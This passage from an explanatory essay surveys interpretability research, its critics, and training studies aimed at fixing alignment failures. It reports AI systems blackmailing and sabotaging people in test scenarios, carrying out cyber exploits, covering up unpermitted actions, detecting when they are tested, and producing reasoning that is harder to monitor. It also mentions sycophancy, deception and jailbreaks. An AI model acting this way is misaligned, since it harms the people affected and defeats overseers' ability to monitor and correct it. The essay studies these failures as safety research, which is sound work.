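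*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile. It argues that interpretability research takes extra work but has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so methods survive because they improve scores rather than because they produce understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up. This seems too harsh, since such descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training examples that made a model answer in Russian.

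One reader of the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had pursued only plans with a visible benefit within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

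The DeepMind team's main example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, came from a group at Anthropic that works rather differently. Jack Lindsey, who leads that work, told the DeepMind researchers that measurable tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but not particularly helpful while looking for it.

### Doubts about the whole programme

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott want to scale back mechanistic research. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a large network is a complex system like the weather or a brain, and that its behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict rain by tracing molecules, and people can't fully explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it.

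Their most specific argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could presumably replace the model with something much smaller. In practice, a short description has to leave out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones.

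The argument works against a short explanation of a whole language model. It applies less to a short explanation of a single behaviour, which can be correct but incomplete. "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" passed its test, though it left out the model's direct link from Dallas to Austin, which is the kind of omission Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

Hendrycks and Hiscott agree with the ambitious researchers that the danger lies in the unexplained cases. The ambitious researchers therefore think they must explain those cases too, but Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that this can't be done.

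They also point to the field's record. Like Been Kim, they criticise explanation tools that give much the same result for trained and random networks. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers found a different pattern in another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

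The essay dates from May 2025, before some of the more useful results, such as the work on test awareness and the explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers under harmful prompts. These results weaken the claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They give less support to the ambitious programme, because none of them required a complete account of the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott do not object to steering either. They favour representation engineering, which they call a top-down approach. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them. Most steering vectors, including every difference of means, fit this description. They reject the idea that a developer first has to know which neurons and circuits produce the pattern.

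Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, goes further in a parable about an image classifier that makes an offensive mistake about one group of people. A skilled interpretability researcher studies the network in great detail and forms a convincing hypothesis, but an edit based on it creates a new mistake. An engineer who knows nothing about the network's internals looks at the training data instead, finds very few pictures of that group, and has the model retrained on better data, which mostly solves the problem.

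Simple methods have helped with real problems. OpenAI audited its datasets and traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, and researchers repaired emergent misalignment by training on about 120 good examples. Even the DeepMind team calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline for methods that use a model's internals in training.

But the engineer succeeds because the flaw is visible in the data. Emergent misalignment is harder to catch this way, because insecure code doesn't look like it would teach a model malice. To address such cases, Bhalla and colleagues use SAE features to predict what a dataset will teach. Their method is also a way of inspecting data, so the two approaches are less opposed than they appear in the parable.

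### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the main group pursuing the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had focused on decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how they work together. It now puts more effort into research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into studying models at other levels of abstraction.

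Reading what a model writes may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the method that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem will work less often, and developers will more often need tools that read activations.

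Another reason is that some model behavior needs investigating. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation drove its decision. These questions are about single events, where the DeepMind team also expects interpretability to work best.

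The two best-known interpretability teams at AI companies have moved in the same direction, about a year apart. Lindsey presents the change as a choice about what is most useful now, and still lists basic research on how models think and generalise among the team's directions. The announcement does not prove that complete explanations are impossible.

In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks in recent months about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, one of the more ambitious interpretability groups. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that neurons are readable after all. The talks suggest that OpenAI sees commercial or scientific value in Goodfire's work, but it could want the team for reasons other than believing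 its boldest claim.

### Ten alignment failures, treated by trial and error

AI can now do a great deal of trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study Anthropic released in August 2026, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five copies at a time read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

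The study measures progress on each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1. Each problem has three to five benchmarks, and the study combines their results with a geometric mean so that a method can't make up for failing on one benchmark by doing well on the others. Closing 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 0.43, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores 0.

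According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten problems, they also improved scores on a benchmark that Claude had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they also reduced the problem in open-ended audits, where another AI model makes up new scenarios. This is strong evidence that trial and error can do more than fit the benchmark it targets. The variety of benchmarks mattered, since optimising for only one did not produce a result that generalised.

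Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but a modest loss seems more likely than none. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its score on a test of general ability was clearly lower than the original model's, allowing for sampling error. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a loss of about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be chance by itself, but all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times if the results were independent and training had no effect. That figure is only a rough guide, because some of the ten share a starting model and so aren't fully independent.

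Some of the methods Claude used came from interpretability research, so the study doesn't test engineering without interpretability either. To reduce sycophancy, Claude used activation steering to make the small model produce less flattering answers, then trained the model on those answers. Its methods against jailbreaks included editing the direction that controls refusals. Claude found these techniques in the literature and kept them because they raised the score, which is roughly what the pragmatists recommend.

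In a harder test with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Claude Sonnet 5 chose that solution by its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so the comparison may make the solution look better than it is.

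Success in such an experiment doesn't always carry over to production models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier project in which nine copies of Claude far outperformed human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The effect disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production models.

Trial and error also needs a way to score each attempt, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Even a good benchmark can miss rare failures. Their benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, and a model that passes all 200 could still fail up to about 1.5% of the time. With a million conversations a day, that would be up to about 15,000 failures a day, assuming real conversations resemble the test. Chen and colleagues also note that they didn't test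 whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

A test can't cover every situation, so developers need training whose effects carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for such training at Anthropic. Their starting point was the tendency of Claude 4 models to blackmail or sabotage people in invented scenarios. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such scenarios:

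| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on ten thousand examples of the right action had little effect. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. Training on examples of an AI giving a user advice worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI giving advice never has to resist a temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit.

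The quality of the answers seems to explain most of this. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%, hardly better than with no training. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which resembled the tests. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

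None of this required looking at activations, but hypotheses guided the trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations of the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged it by accident, some other part of the training might have, or the safety training might have had a gap. In the last case, the model would treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behave like the AIs in science fiction. They favour the third explanation, partly because the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That explanation also suggested writing better stories as a remedy. The work therefore improved understanding of the model in terms of characters and stories rather than neurons.

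The tests don't show what the model learned. It may have absorbed ethical principles, a more consistent idea of its own character, or a style of answering that happens to go with good behaviour in these audits. These would lead to different behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, so good test results may not carry over. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

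Lindsey's assessment seven months later was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement by someone who sees a lot of Anthropic's internal work, and it doesn't rest on a single measurement, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report controlled experiments on a few behaviours in older models. The two are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly and had to try many datasets to find one that did better.

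They lack a way to tell in advance which dataset that will be. Comparing a model's internals before and after training might help, and the DeepMind team recommends this as a way to show safety researchers what their techniques changed. For broad traits like ethical judgement, this is still mostly a proposal.

### What kind of explanation is this?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed a definition of mechanistic interpretability under which an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe a chain of causes from input to output, and be something an experiment could disprove.

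The account of modular addition meets all four. It identifies directions in the activations, describes how the network combines them, and predicted which ones researchers could delete without harm. The account of Gemini's shutdown problem and Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of blackmail are both causal and could have turned out wrong, but neither refers to anything inside the network. Casper's engineer explains the classifier's mistake by its training data, which isn't part of the network. A steering vector that an algorithm has fitted to a behaviour is inside the network while it runs, but by itself it doesn't explain how the behaviour comes about.

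By this standard, much of what has helped developers so far isn't mechanistic explanation, but it isn't worse for that reason. An explanation in terms of stories about AI can be the right one for choosing training data, just as a doctor can advise against smoking without tracing every mutation. But a developer who wants to edit a particular layer needs to know what that layer does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer criteria for judging explanations. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, so its details can't be changed without spoiling its predictions. The label "green" is easy to vary, since it fitted two features that behaved differently, but the description "feeds into the features for hex codes" is hard to vary and correctly predicted which answer would change.

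Finally, they identify an assumption on which the whole field depends, which they call explanatory optimism. This is roughly the conjecture that the important behaviours of neural networks have explanations people can understand. AI Frontiers' essay describes almost the same assumption, that AI reasoning consists of specific processes people can grasp, and objects that nobody has established it. The conjecture may also hold for only some behaviours. Each success, such as the planned rhyme or the hidden Texas, supports it for one behaviour, and researchers tend to publish the cases that worked. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the behaviours first, perhaps from a list of incidents that developers need to understand, and then count how many anyone could explain.
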